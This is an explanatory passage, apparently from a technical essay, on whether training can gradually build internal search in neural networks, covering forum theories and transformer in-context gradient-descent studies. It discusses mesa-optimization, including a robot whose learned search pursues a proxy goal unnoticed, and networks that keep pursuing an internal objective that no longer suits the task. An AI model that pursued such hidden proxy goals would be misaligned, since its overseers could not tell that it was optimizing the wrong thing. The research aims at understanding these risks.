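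The calculation can't produce a loss like this, because it assumes that the heuristics have no preference among the candidates and that the evaluator is equally accurate for all of them. In practice, a value output trained alongside good heuristics may be accurate only for the kinds of action those heuristics choose. Its accuracy could start well above zero by the usual measures, and it could still guide search poorly.

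Hamrick and colleagues also trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| How the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead, only to compute what the policy should learn | 46.7% |
| Full search to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Full search only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
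| Full search for both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| Full search during training and testing | 100% |

In MuZero, most of the benefit came from using search to train better heuristics. Once the policy had learned from the search, searching again at test time usually added little, although it made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, which suggests that search depth, at least, could develop gradually. But MuZero had a working selection mechanism from the first step of training, so its results can't show whether gradient descent would build one.

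### How good heuristics weaken the incentive

In the calculation, σ is the variation in value that heuristics leave unexplained. As heuristics improve, σ shrinks and the gain from search shrinks in proportion. The plateau also gets longer, because a and b grow at rates proportional to σ.

If the penalty for running the search stays at 5% of the original σ, the accuracy its parts need also rises as σ shrinks. With four candidates, two equally accurate parts each need an accuracy of 0.31 instead of 0.22 once σ has halved, and 0.70 once it has fallen to a tenth. When σ is below about a twentieth of its original size, even a perfect search among four candidates gains less than this penalty. Individual heuristics can help on their own, so they will often improve first. If the search develops slowly, most of its potential benefit may be gone by the time it works.

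Engineered systems show how far heuristics can replace search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search during play. In *How Much Planning Is Enough* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), several planners needed between 3.3% and 80% of their usual search to control simulated robots about as well as they did with the full amount. INTACT, a planner that has also learned to propose actions directly, needed only 3.3% on three of its four tasks. On the same three tasks, LeWM, which starts its search without learned proposals, needed between 13.3% and 80%.

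Search can still add a lot to a network's learned heuristics. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), increasing the search from 200 to 1,600 visits per move raised a chess program's match score from 0.318 to 0.748, with the same trained network and the same opponent.

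## Proposed steps from reflexes to general-purpose search

Even a crude search can help a network, but training starts from random parameters, which contain no search. Writers on AI safety forums have proposed several ways training could turn simple reflexes into a planner. These proposals are thought experiments, not experimental findings. They go through roughly the same stages, illustrated here by a robot learning to fetch a cup.

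### A robot that fetches a cup

The simplest stage is a fixed reflex. When the cup appears in the middle of the camera image, the robot drives forward and closes its gripper. This works better than moving at random, but it fails whenever the robot can't see the cup.

A rule that uses inferred state removes that error. The network infers from earlier images that the cup is behind the sofa, and the rule steers the robot there. But the rule does not account for the effects of the robot's movements, so the robot may knock over a vase on the way.

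To avoid the vase, the network needs a rule that uses a predicted next state, such as "if reaching forward would hit something, don't reach". Each such rule checks one action, so a set covering every action amounts to a one-step search. Networks that choose between actions usually score each one and favour the highest. If predicted results raise or lower those scores, the network's ordinary output stage can select the action, and training doesn't have to build a separate mechanism for it.

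That shortcut works only for single actions, and some errors take several moves to avoid. Suppose the robot moves one square at a time and scores each position by its distance to the cup in squares, ignoring obstacles. The cup is two squares ahead, with a box on the square in between. Every available move takes the robot further away, so with one move of look-ahead it stays put. Stepping sideways and then forward returns it to its original distance. A second step forward brings it closer than it started, so three moves of look-ahead are enough to find the way round.

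Looking two moves ahead already helps in other cases, such as when two squares look equally close to the cup but one is a dead end. Short look-ahead in one domain can therefore grow one move at a time, with each extra move removing some errors. The network also has more sequences to check, from 4 for one move to 16 for two and 64 for three, unless it rules some out early.

The robot might learn one look-ahead for driving between rooms and another for handling objects. Neither would find a plan for fetching a cup from a closed drawer with a chair in front of it, because the robot has to move the chair before it can drive up to the drawer. Look-ahead shared between domains removes these errors. It also helps in domains that are too rare in training for the network to learn a separate look-ahead for each. But it removes no errors on tasks that the separate versions already handle, so training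 puts little pressure on the network to merge them unless mixed tasks are common or the network is short of capacity.

The last stage is search that accepts any goal, which is roughly how John Wentworth (2022) defined general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. The robot could then carry out a new request, such as putting the cup where the dog can't reach it. But the loss measures errors only on goals that come up in training, so this stage helps only if training keeps presenting new ones. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that agents in the world constantly meet new goals, and often face problems for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response. Ruthenis added that developers already create a similar pressure by not repeating training examples. Like the earlier argument from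 diverse tasks, this suggests that general search would be useful, but not that training can produce it.

### Rules over a growing world model

Ruthenis gives a more detailed version of this route in *Convergence Towards World-Models*. It treats the environment as a network of variables that affect one another. The agent observes some of them and sets others directly, but its reward may depend on variables several links away. If the robot's reward depended only on the position of its gripper, it could just move the gripper to the right place. Because the reward depends on the cup, the robot also has to allow for whatever else affects the cup, such as the drawer around it. Each extra link adds more causes and a longer delay, so rules that respond only to the camera image become less adequate.

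At first the agent can only guess at rules that connect observations to actions. It gets some information about how the environment behaves by finding out which guesses worked. In the simplest version of the model, the agent then extends its picture of the environment one link at a time, and new rules can refer to each variable it adds. For example, a chess player's rule might respond to a combination of the opponent's past moves and probable next moves.

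A rule may respond to a situation by always giving the same response, looking one up in a table, or doing a more complicated calculation. It may also run what Ruthenis calls a planning loop, which searches the world model for actions that would give some variable a chosen value. Some loops may search only one part of the model, such as the part that deals with chess. But if one loop can search the whole model, Ruthenis sees every reason for training to connect all the rules to it, because a shared loop takes less memory than many separate ones.

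The account gives a good reason why rules that use a larger world model should outperform earlier ones. It explains search less well, because it lists lookup tables and planning loops as possible contents of a rule but describes no steps between them. The memory saving also comes only with the finished design. Gradient descent favors freeing up parameters only if doing so lowers a penalty such as weight decay or lets the network reduce its error elsewhere.

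### Rules that are already good enough

In the same model, the sequence might stop early. Ruthenis gives each rule a weight that grows with its past success and helps settle conflicts between rules. An early rule may control a proxy, a variable that usually accompanies reward, because the agent's world model doesn't yet include the variable that matters. By the time a better rule becomes possible, the old one may have a large weight and already collect most of the reward. Ruthenis concludes that the better rule would then never displace it.

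Suppose the cup is on the kitchen table in 95% of training episodes, and the robot has learned to go to the table. A rule that tracked the cup itself could succeed every time, but it could improve on the old rule in only one episode out of 20. If an early version of the tracker finds the cup 60% of the time, giving it full control would cut the robot's success rate from 95% to 60%. Using it only when the table is empty would raise the rate to 98%. The tracker can therefore develop gradually as an exception to the old rule, but not as an outright replacement for it.

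"Never" is probably too strong for gradient descent. The remaining 5% of failures still produce a gradient, so a better rule should usually improve slowly unless it has an ongoing drawback that outweighs the gain. Ruthenis's conclusion depends on what *Convergence Towards World-Models* calls friction, which makes established rules hard to replace. Ruthenis accepts in the same post that the problem wouldn't arise if slightly better rules regularly replaced older ones, but thought this unlikely without advanced, probably intelligent oversight.

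An entrenched rule could also affect the goal of any search that later develops inside it. If training improves the table rule by adding a planning loop, that loop will search for routes to the table. The robot would then search competently for the wrong thing, and nobody would notice in 95% of episodes.

### Shard theory and proto-planning

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed to explain how people come to value things, describes the middle stages in more detail. A shard is a group of learned influences on decisions that activate in particular situations and push towards a particular kind of outcome. Their main example is a baby who learns to get juice.

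The baby first learns to grab juice that is in front of it. Later, its world model can represent juice that is out of sight. If the baby happens to turn around, it sees the juice and grabs it by reflex. The taste then reinforces both turning around and grabbing. After many such episodes, the baby turns around because its world model represents juice behind it.

Pope and Turner think "proto-planning" rules can develop at this point. One such rule would carry out a motor command if the baby's world model predicts that it will bring juice into view. Reinforcement can strengthen these rules one at a time, because each helps the baby get juice without the others. The baby has already learned what its movements do by predicting what it will sense next, so it doesn't need reward to learn the predictions. Prediction training could similarly give a network a head start on its world model.

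Conflicts between shards then start to produce a mechanism for selecting plans. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice gets neither. Learning should therefore reinforce some way of settling on a single plan. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding, in which each shard raises the chance of choosing plans that lead to the outcomes it has learned to promote.

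The route is attractive because every early step brings its own reward. One critic objected that the account starts with simple if-then rules and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, and asked what happens in between. A defender of the theory replied that the gap was smaller, but still substantial. The juice example covers rules based on inferred states and predicted next states quite well, but it doesn't explain how a baby would come to compare sequences of several actions, or how separate planning rules would become one procedure.

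Turner offered a gut guess about the last part in comments on *Value Formation*, a later post in which Ruthenis extended the model. Turner suggested that a juice shard and a milk shard would probably share the machinery for grabbing a cup. Similarly, five rules shouldn't each need their own way of working out whether the far side of a room is reachable. General-purpose search might then develop gradually as these shared interfaces came to cover more and more goals.

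### Whether the search is made of heuristics

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis defines general-purpose search as a function that takes a world model and some target values, and returns the actions that bring the world as close to those values as possible. Turner objected that people don't plan like this. Someone who wants ice cream within three hours doesn't look for the plan most certain to get it, which might mean spending all their money hiring friends to buy it from different shops. Turner expected the search itself to be a set of heuristics that are useful for many goals. One heuristic might check recent memory for relevant information, and another might generate five possible outcomes for the active shards to rank.

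Ruthenis replied that the search wouldn't consider every plan, and that the problem it received would include how much effort to spend. Someone buying ice cream would therefore plan briefly and rely on habits. Ruthenis conceded that writing the search as a minimization was somewhat misleading, but still held that it would be a distinct and fairly simple algorithm, not itself made of heuristics. It would draw on the knowledge in the world model, much of which consists of heuristics. The algorithm would be far simpler than the world model and roughly the same whatever the goal.

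Turner's and Ruthenis's positions overlap, because a procedure that suggests five outcomes, ranks them and picks the best is a search by the definition used for A*, even if heuristics do the suggesting and ranking. If Turner is right, most of the pieces have other uses, and training can improve them separately. Ruthenis's account also requires the network to learn an algorithm that coordinates the pieces, which may be of little use until it works.

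In a comment on Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested that an agent that can produce new heuristics to suit a problem should cope with novel tasks far better than one that keeps reusing the few it has. An experimenter could test for this ability by moving an agent to an environment where its old shortcuts fail. If the agent soon found new ones without further training, that would be evidence for a general procedure of the kind Ruthenis describes, though a large enough set of heuristics might produce the same result.

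### The case for a coordinated jump

*Value Formation* also contains an argument that counts against gradual assembly. Ruthenis assumes that training makes only small improvements, and considers an agent with decent heuristics into which training has "just now" built general-purpose search. The search still needs a goal. Before training could connect it to the training objective, the network would have to represent that objective, which could take many updates. Until then the search would contribute nothing, so Ruthenis argues that "there just aren't gradients" leading from an idle search to one that pursues the objective.

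Ruthenis's solution is for the existing rules to take control of the search. By this stage, the rules share a world model and a channel for signalling how strongly each should act. Small changes could let a rule use these to pass a problem to the search, influence how the search works on it, or override the answer. For example, the rule that makes the robot fetch cups could use a route from the search instead of its own crude one. The search would then be useful at once, because the rules already tend to produce good outcomes.

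But the argument about idle search also applies to the period before the search exists, which the post leaves out. If no rule uses the search, its parameters get no useful gradient. If the search doesn't yet return useful answers, using it doesn't improve the rules. Training therefore can't build a general search separately and connect it later, except by accident. The search has to develop from something that already affects the output.

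Ruthenis mentions three places where search could develop: the mechanism that settles conflicts between rules, a single rule, or the world model, for instance as part of its model of a person. All three would already be useful, so the objection doesn't rule them out. The first already picks between competing actions, and it would become more search-like if the weight given to each action came to depend on its predicted results. This route seems the easiest of the three to picture as a series of small improvements, but Ruthenis doesn't work out the steps.

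In a separate forum debate, one writer argued that it was extremely difficult for training to produce internal optimizers at all. Optimization algorithms usually repeat a step many times, and a standard transformer would have to learn that step separately in every layer, as Vendrov had pointed out about recursion.

The writer withdrew this argument after learning of experiments in which transformers appeared to run something like gradient descent internally. Another participant suggested that this happens because attention is already mathematically close to one step of gradient descent on a simple problem, so each layer needs only a modest adjustment to perform a step. A third pointed out that if a single step lowers the loss, training will reinforce it even when no other layer does anything similar. Each extra layer can then add a step, which is a very simple form of gradual assembly.

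This answers the claim that every internal optimizer is hard to reach, but it may not apply to many others. The participant who proposed the explanation also thought that most optimization algorithms could still be forbiddingly hard to find if the network's architecture doesn't bring them as close as it brings gradient descent. One step of gradient descent improves a single answer to a numerical problem. Planning a route to the cup requires the network to represent several courses of action and predict their results, and attention has neither ability built in.

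### Doubts that reflexes turn into planning

A 2023 essay rejects the idea that reflexes generalize into heuristics and heuristics into planning, at least in humans. It argues that human long-term planning consists of many separate behaviours that people learn from each other. For example, it proposes that someone who orders a cake a week in advance has picked up the habit of ordering food ahead, and isn't searching a world model for ways to get cake. The reward comes a week after the order, so it's hard to see how the brain would learn to connect the two. According to this view, habits look goal-directed because the ones that led to success gained status and spread over thousands of years.

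The evidence for this is mainly introspection, and the essay includes a warning that its author has barely any knowledge of the relevant fields. The argument about delay also applies only to long-term plans. A robot gets its reward within seconds of turning towards a cup, and the essay accepts that people have very general heuristics for dealing with their immediate surroundings. The lower stages could therefore be right even if the essay is right about the highest one. In that case, general planning would come from imitating behaviour that cultural selection had already shaped, and training wouldn't have to assemble it from look-ahead in separate domains.

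### Search without a separate module

All these accounts treat search as something a network eventually has, but some researchers doubt that it would be a distinguishable part of the network. They compare a trained network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on judgements shaped by years of slower analysis rather than searching through a tree of moves. With a little more time, the grandmaster might look ahead along a few lines, skipping familiar steps and ignoring most alternatives. This process combines pieces of search with heuristics and doesn't match any standard algorithm.

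Their main reason is again that a standard transformer would have to learn a repeated step in every layer, which they thought was a poor use of space. They predicted that a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm can play both. They also predicted that networks trained on small knapsack problems, which involve packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, wouldn't rediscover the standard solutions. One of these, dynamic programming, finds the best value for each smaller weight limit and builds up from there.

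A commenter disagreed on both points. The commenter argued that networks can store many features in the same space, so they may have room to repeat a search process in every layer if it lowers the loss on enough tasks. The commenter also expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight to learn dynamic programming. One of the original authors replied that seeing this happen would change their view "quite a bit".

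If search is not a separate module, there may be no moment when a network finishes building it. The researchers who proposed this view expected internal search to increase gradually, which would give people time to study it before it became powerful. They also expected the lack of a sharp threshold to make it harder to build a general test for whether a network is searching.

However, that gradualness comes partly from the definition. If any mixture of heuristics and pieces of search counts as a little search, search will nearly always seem to increase gradually. The pieces may still depend on each other, whether each has its own module or is spread over 20 layers. A network with no distinct search module could therefore still plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly.

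One proposal is to look for smaller operations instead of a complete search, such as generating options, scoring them, comparing them, eliminating some and modifying others. Most of these are more precisely defined than search as a whole, and researchers could look for each one in successive training checkpoints. If scoring appeared and improved the network's answers while it still considered only one option, that would be direct evidence of a useful partial search. If several operations appeared together just as the error fell, that would suggest a coordinated jump, unless probes had missed earlier versions of them.

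## Transformers trained to run gradient descent on their input

Large language models can learn a task from their prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, a model will often translate the new word, even though its parameters haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model can only learn from the examples while it processes the prompt, so some researchers suspected that transformers contain a learning algorithm. In small transformers trained on simple regression problems, that algorithm was very close to gradient descent. Researchers also know a good deal about how training builds it, which is rare for an optimization process inside a network.

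### How one attention layer takes a gradient step

A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token by three adjustable matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. How well token j's query matches token i's key determines how much of token i's value goes into token j. In linear attention, a simplified version, the layer changes each token e_j by the rule

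e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_j)

where P is a fourth adjustable matrix. Standard attention also applies a softmax, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found settings of these matrices that make one linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. Their prompts contain N examples, each a token that holds an input x_i and its answer y_i. A last token holds a new input x_q, with a 0 in place of the answer. The task is to find weights w that make w·x_i close to y_i, which means reducing the loss

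L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²

One gradient step of size η, starting from w = 0, gives

Δw = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i

In the construction, queries and keys copy the x part of each token, values copy the y part with its sign reversed, and P multiplies the result by η/N. The layer therefore makes the change

y_j ← y_j − (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_j) = y_j − Δw·x_j

The network subtracts the new w's prediction from each answer, leaving the unexplained remainder, and never stores w itself. In the last token, the 0 becomes −Δw·x_q, and reversing the sign gives the prediction. A second layer can take another step by doing the same to the remainders.

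Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so each answer is twice the input, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 3. Further layers with the same settings bring the prediction closer to the true answer of 6.

| Layers | Implied w | Remainders of the two answers | Prediction for 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
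| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

Each layer halves the error, so the first one helps even if the network has no others. A weaker step would help too. With η = 0.1, the first prediction would be 1.5, which is still better than 0. This optimizer therefore has no initial disadvantage like the one in the earlier toy model of search.

A single layer with η = 0.4 would predict exactly 6 here, but the right step size depends on the prompt. If the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same layer would predict 24 instead of 6. More layers are useful because several smaller steps work for a wider range of prompts.

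The table, however, compares networks of different depths and doesn't follow one network through training. Training adjusts every layer at once, starting from random weights, and a network needs suitable queries, keys and values to run even one step of gradient descent on its input. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but only experiments or a theory of training can establish whether training finds them.

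### What the trained networks computed

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a constant supply of new regression problems, each with 10 examples of 10 input numbers. On 10,000 further problems, the trained layer had the same loss as their construction with the best step size they could find, and made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones. A network with weights halfway between the two also had the same loss, so there was no sign of a barrier between them.

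The two networks also got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than any in training. Two methods that matched only on the training problems would probably have differed on these larger inputs, so this is good evidence that the trained layer was taking a gradient step.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues explained most of this difference with a variant they called GD++, in which each layer also adjusts the inputs. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions hardly moves along the shallow ones. The adjustment makes the steepness more even across directions. With a separate step size and adjustment strength for each layer, ten numbers in all, GD++ matched a five-layer network almost perfectly.

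Early in training, the two-layer and five-layer networks behaved much like plain gradient descent, and only later did they come to match GD++ better. This looks like gradual assembly, in which a simple working optimizer forms first and is then refined. However, the comparison used the networks' predictions and their sensitivity to the input, so it doesn't show which weights changed when. For the five-layer network, mixing trained and constructed weights raised the loss, which makes the match less certain than for one layer.

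Softmax attention made the task harder. A single layer with one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) couldn't match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the network subtracted one head's output from the other's and cancelled most of the softmax distortion. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that softmax attention trained from random starting weights consistently developed a related arrangement, in which the heads' output weights sum to zero.

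### When the gradient step needs a copying layer

In these experiments, each token already contained both an input and its answer. In ordinary text they would be in separate tokens, and the network would have to copy each answer next to its input before it could take a gradient step. Neither the copying nor the gradient step helps without the other, which is also true of the parts of a search.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on this version of the task. It reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent, but training took about ten times as long. The first layer apparently did the copying and the second did the gradient step. The first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token before the loss fell to that level, so the copying layer was already forming while performance was still poor, much like the attention pattern in Gopalani and Hu's experiment.

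Training overcame the dependence, but perhaps only because of the architecture. The researchers couldn't train the network at all with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax attention there, which learns to copy easily. Training time also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and they described the findings as preliminary.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* found the same division of labour in networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. Each sequence came from a simple simulated system in which a hidden rule turned each state into the next. The rule was fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences, so a network had to infer it from the earlier items. The first attention layer learned to join neighbouring items into pairs, and later layers used the pairs to fit a rule.

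A single linear attention layer given ready-made pairs learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, a formula with 16 numbers per head could replace the 3,200 trained ones with almost no loss of accuracy. The deeper networks seemed to combine gradient steps with operations that made the fitting problem easier. They didn't simply take one gradient step per layer, because that would be slow and biased in this setting. As sequences got longer, standard transformers with three and seven softmax layers improved almost exactly as three and seven rounds of the combined method did.

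The evidence for the standard transformers is less direct than for the single linear layer. Linear probes could read the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as the theory predicted. The only other evidence is that the transformers performed similarly to the combined method, which the researchers had tuned for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers. That makes the close match harder to dismiss, although a different algorithm with similar accuracy could also have produced it.

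### A proof that training finds the gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that training leads a transformer to the one-step solution under certain conditions. Each training sequence follows x_{t+1} = W x_t, where W rotates every coordinate by its own fixed angle. The network has to infer W from the sequence so far. Their theorem covers a single layer of linear attention, trained with infinitely small steps on unlimited data.

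Two further conditions do much of the work. The starting weights have to be zero except in the two blocks that the construction uses, where the network starts with multiples of the identity matrix. The first item in the sequence must also come from a suitably symmetrical distribution. Independent coordinates with an average of zero and finite moments are enough. Under these conditions, all the unwanted weights stay at zero, and only two numbers, a and b, change during training. They follow the slope of

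(c₂ − c₁ab)² / 2c₁

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the data. This is the earlier two-parameter example, ½(1 − ab)², with different constants, so it can cause a plateau but not a barrier.

A network can converge to an optimizer and still make poor predictions. Zheng and colleagues proved that when the first item comes from a normal distribution, the trained network's prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. Each coordinate keeps its initial size throughout the sequence, so different sequences need different step sizes, but the layer has only one. When every non-zero coordinate has the same size, a single step gives the right answer. Training produced the best optimizer that one layer could implement, but that optimizer was too weak for most kinds of sequence.

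The proof also depends on the symmetry condition. Zheng and colleagues showed that training doesn't lead to plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with a list of ones. In their simulations, it led to something like preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales different directions before taking a step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this can be much faster than plain gradient descent on typical prompts. The condition on starting weights seems to matter less, since simulations with random starting weights gave the same kind of solution and the same test results.

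### One sudden drop or several

Zheng and colleagues' theorem is mainly about where training ends up. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens during training, for prompts of labelled examples. They compared two ways of storing the same calculation, one that merges the key and query matrices, as theorists often do for convenience, and one that keeps them separate, as real transformers do.

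With merged matrices, a prediction depends on a product of two sets of weights. If both sets start at a small size ε, the loss stays flat for a time proportional to log(1/ε), then falls to its final level in a single drop. The network then performs approximately least-squares regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

With separate matrices, the prediction depends on a product of three sets of weights, and the loss drops several times. At each drop, the network learns to do regression along one more principal component, which is a direction in which the inputs vary. It starts with the direction of most variation and adds the others in decreasing order until it has them all.

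Zhang and colleagues ran this with four input numbers and 31 examples per prompt. The variances along the four directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formulas give the following loss levels and learning times.

| Directions learned | Variance along the newest direction | Loss | Time to learn the newest direction, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |
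| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 16 |

The plateaus in the simulations closely matched the predicted loss levels. The network has learned nothing at the first plateau, but if stopped at any later one, it would have a usable regression method that covers only some directions. This supports the idea that the whole algorithm can be learned gradually. Within each stage, however, a head's query, key and value weights must all grow before the direction learned in that stage is of much use. Near zero, these weights grow in the pattern described earlier for three small factors, so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε.

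Transformers with merged and separate matrices can express the same functions and reach the same solution, but the merged version learns it in a single jump and the separate version learns it in stages. A single sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't prove that an algorithm has no useful partial versions, because the way a network stores the calculation can hide them.

Sharing a part between stages also speeds up training. In real transformers, one head usually has several pairs of key and query directions that all use the same value weights. Once the value weights have grown for the first pair, the other pairs get larger gradients and learn quickly. With eight input directions, Zhang and colleagues saw clear plateaus at eight loss levels when each head had one pair, at four levels with two pairs, and at only two levels with four. If the parts of a search shared weights in this way, the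 network might learn the first part slowly and later parts much faster.

Larger starting weights shortened all the plateaus, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried removed the sudden drops. This probably helps explain a result from von Oswald and colleagues, who started their weights very close to zero. Depending on the random seed, some of their single-head networks made almost no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, whereas two-head networks learned quickly and reliably.

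Zhang and colleagues also trained softmax attention, for which they had no proof, and again saw one drop with merged matrices and several with separate ones.

### How many tasks training needs

Hubinger and colleagues' argument from diverse tasks implies that a network trained on only a few tasks should tend to store answers. Von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiments offer a simple test, because they trained single layers on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 problems instead of a constant supply of new ones. The networks didn't match gradient descent when trained on very few problems, but matched it almost perfectly when trained on more than 2,048.

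In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the correct weights varied around zero from prompt to prompt, so memorizing any particular set of weights didn't reduce the loss. When they drew the weights from other distributions, networks could learn to answer partly from memory. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) presents a theory of a one-layer network in which the number of training tasks is one of the main quantities.

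A network may also learn a more general method than its training problems require. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) considers a linear transformer that applies the same layer to its own output several times before it answers. More repetitions push the network towards general gradient descent and improve its answers on unfamiliar kinds of data, even if its loss on familiar data is already zero. The extra generality comes from a restriction on what the repeated layer can express.

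### Doubts about large language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the regression results are weak evidence about real language models. They objected partly because experimenters had trained their networks on the same kind of regression prompts used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* partly answers this objection, because its networks learned by predicting the next item in a sequence and could then do some regression without further training. But the sequences were still artificial, and each followed a single fixed rule.

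Shen and colleagues also objected to the weights in the construction. For LLaMA-7B, a language model released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and the real proportion is much lower. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of certain matrices need to match. This weakens the objection, because two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros. A harder problem is that the construction divides by the number of examples, and it isn't clear how a language model would adjust that divisor from prompt to prompt.

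Shen and colleagues found more direct evidence in the behaviour of LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but the model's answers changed when the researchers reordered the examples in its prompt. The model's answers also changed more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the training method used one example at a time.

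The prompted model and the fine-tuned copies also gave different answers. Shen and colleagues compared their ten most probable next tokens on four text-classification datasets, using up to eight examples. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders produced more similar lists than a prompt and a fine-tuned copy did. Fine-tuning also needed far more examples than prompting to reach similar accuracy. On a news-classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, which was close to the accuracy of prompting.

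These results count strongly against the claim that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are less informative about whether some part of the model fits a small internal model by gradient steps. Shen and colleagues tested this only by fine-tuning the value weights of one middle layer or one deep layer, and they acknowledged that they couldn't search every possible part. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". They also suggested that a language model may often recognize a familiar task from the examples and use what it already knows, which would explain why it needs so few examples.

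Linear attention may also be a poor model of transformers in general. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues for using it because training small linear transformers resembles training full-size ones in several ways, including an uneven loss landscape and an advantage for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, over the basic method. This supports using linear attention to study training, but it doesn't establish that large models learn the same algorithm. Researchers have also extended the theory beyond linear regression. For example, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into categories.

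### Whether this counts as mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues described their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers. The regression networks only loosely meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the term, which requires an explicitly represented objective. A one-layer network computes a correction that reduces the squared error, but it never computes the squared error itself. The same calculation can also be described without mentioning an objective, as a form of kernel smoothing, in which a prediction is a sum of known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one.

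Von Oswald and colleagues replied that this description applies only to a single layer. In a deeper network, each layer works on the errors left by the previous layers, which is easier to describe as repeated optimization. In the worked example, the remainders 2 and 4 shrink to 1 and 2 and then to 0.5 and 1. Their size determines the next correction, so they partly serve as an evaluator. But the network improves one candidate w at a time, whereas A* compares several routes and picks one, so these networks optimize but do not search by the definition used for A*.

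They do resemble the mesa-optimizers that worry safety researchers in one way, because they can keep optimizing an internal objective that no longer suits the task. The networks in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* learned to treat every pair of neighbouring items as an input and its answer, which was right for the training sequences. When the researchers gave them regression prompts, in which inputs and answers alternated, the networks also tried to predict each new input from the previous answer, although the two were unrelated. A prompt with n examples contains n − 1 of these false pairs. The networks' predictions were worse than they could have been, and at first they deteriorated as the prompt got longer.

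Here the mistake only made some predictions less accurate. Nothing in the task depends on the network's answer, so the network has no actions to choose between or consequences to predict, which is why Taufeeque and colleagues didn't count regression as agentic. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the theory to tasks with actions and rewards, but notes that earlier proofs about training apply only to supervised problems like regression.

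Regression is also unusually easy to solve in stages. The squared error has a single lowest point, so any small enough step towards it improves the prediction. If the right value of w is 2, for example, moving w from 0 to 1 halves the prediction error. Planning often lacks this property, because the first half of a route may be useless if the network can't find the rest.

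## Networks trained to carry out reinforcement learning internally

A network that fits a line to the examples in its prompt only has to predict, because its answers don't affect which examples it gets. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine both what it learns and the reward it gets, so it also has to choose what to try. Researchers have trained networks to do this kind of learning internally, so that they improve at a new task by trial and error while their weights stay fixed.

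### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks. These keep a hidden state h, a list of numbers that passes from each step to the next. If a is the last action and r is the reward that followed it, the new hidden state is

h(t) = F(h(t−1), a(t−1), r(t−1))

and the next action depends on h(t). Training sets the weights inside F and then stops. Rewards can still change h after that, and h changes what the network does. For example, one number in h could hold a running count of how often an action has paid. A transformer can do without a hidden state because it processes the whole record of past actions and rewards again at every step.

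Ordinary training is usually too slow to adapt a network within an episode (one run at a task), because it makes small changes to the weights, often only after the episode has ended. If the best action differs between episodes and the network can find it only by trying actions, the network has to store what it learns in its activity.

### From repeating a win to exploring

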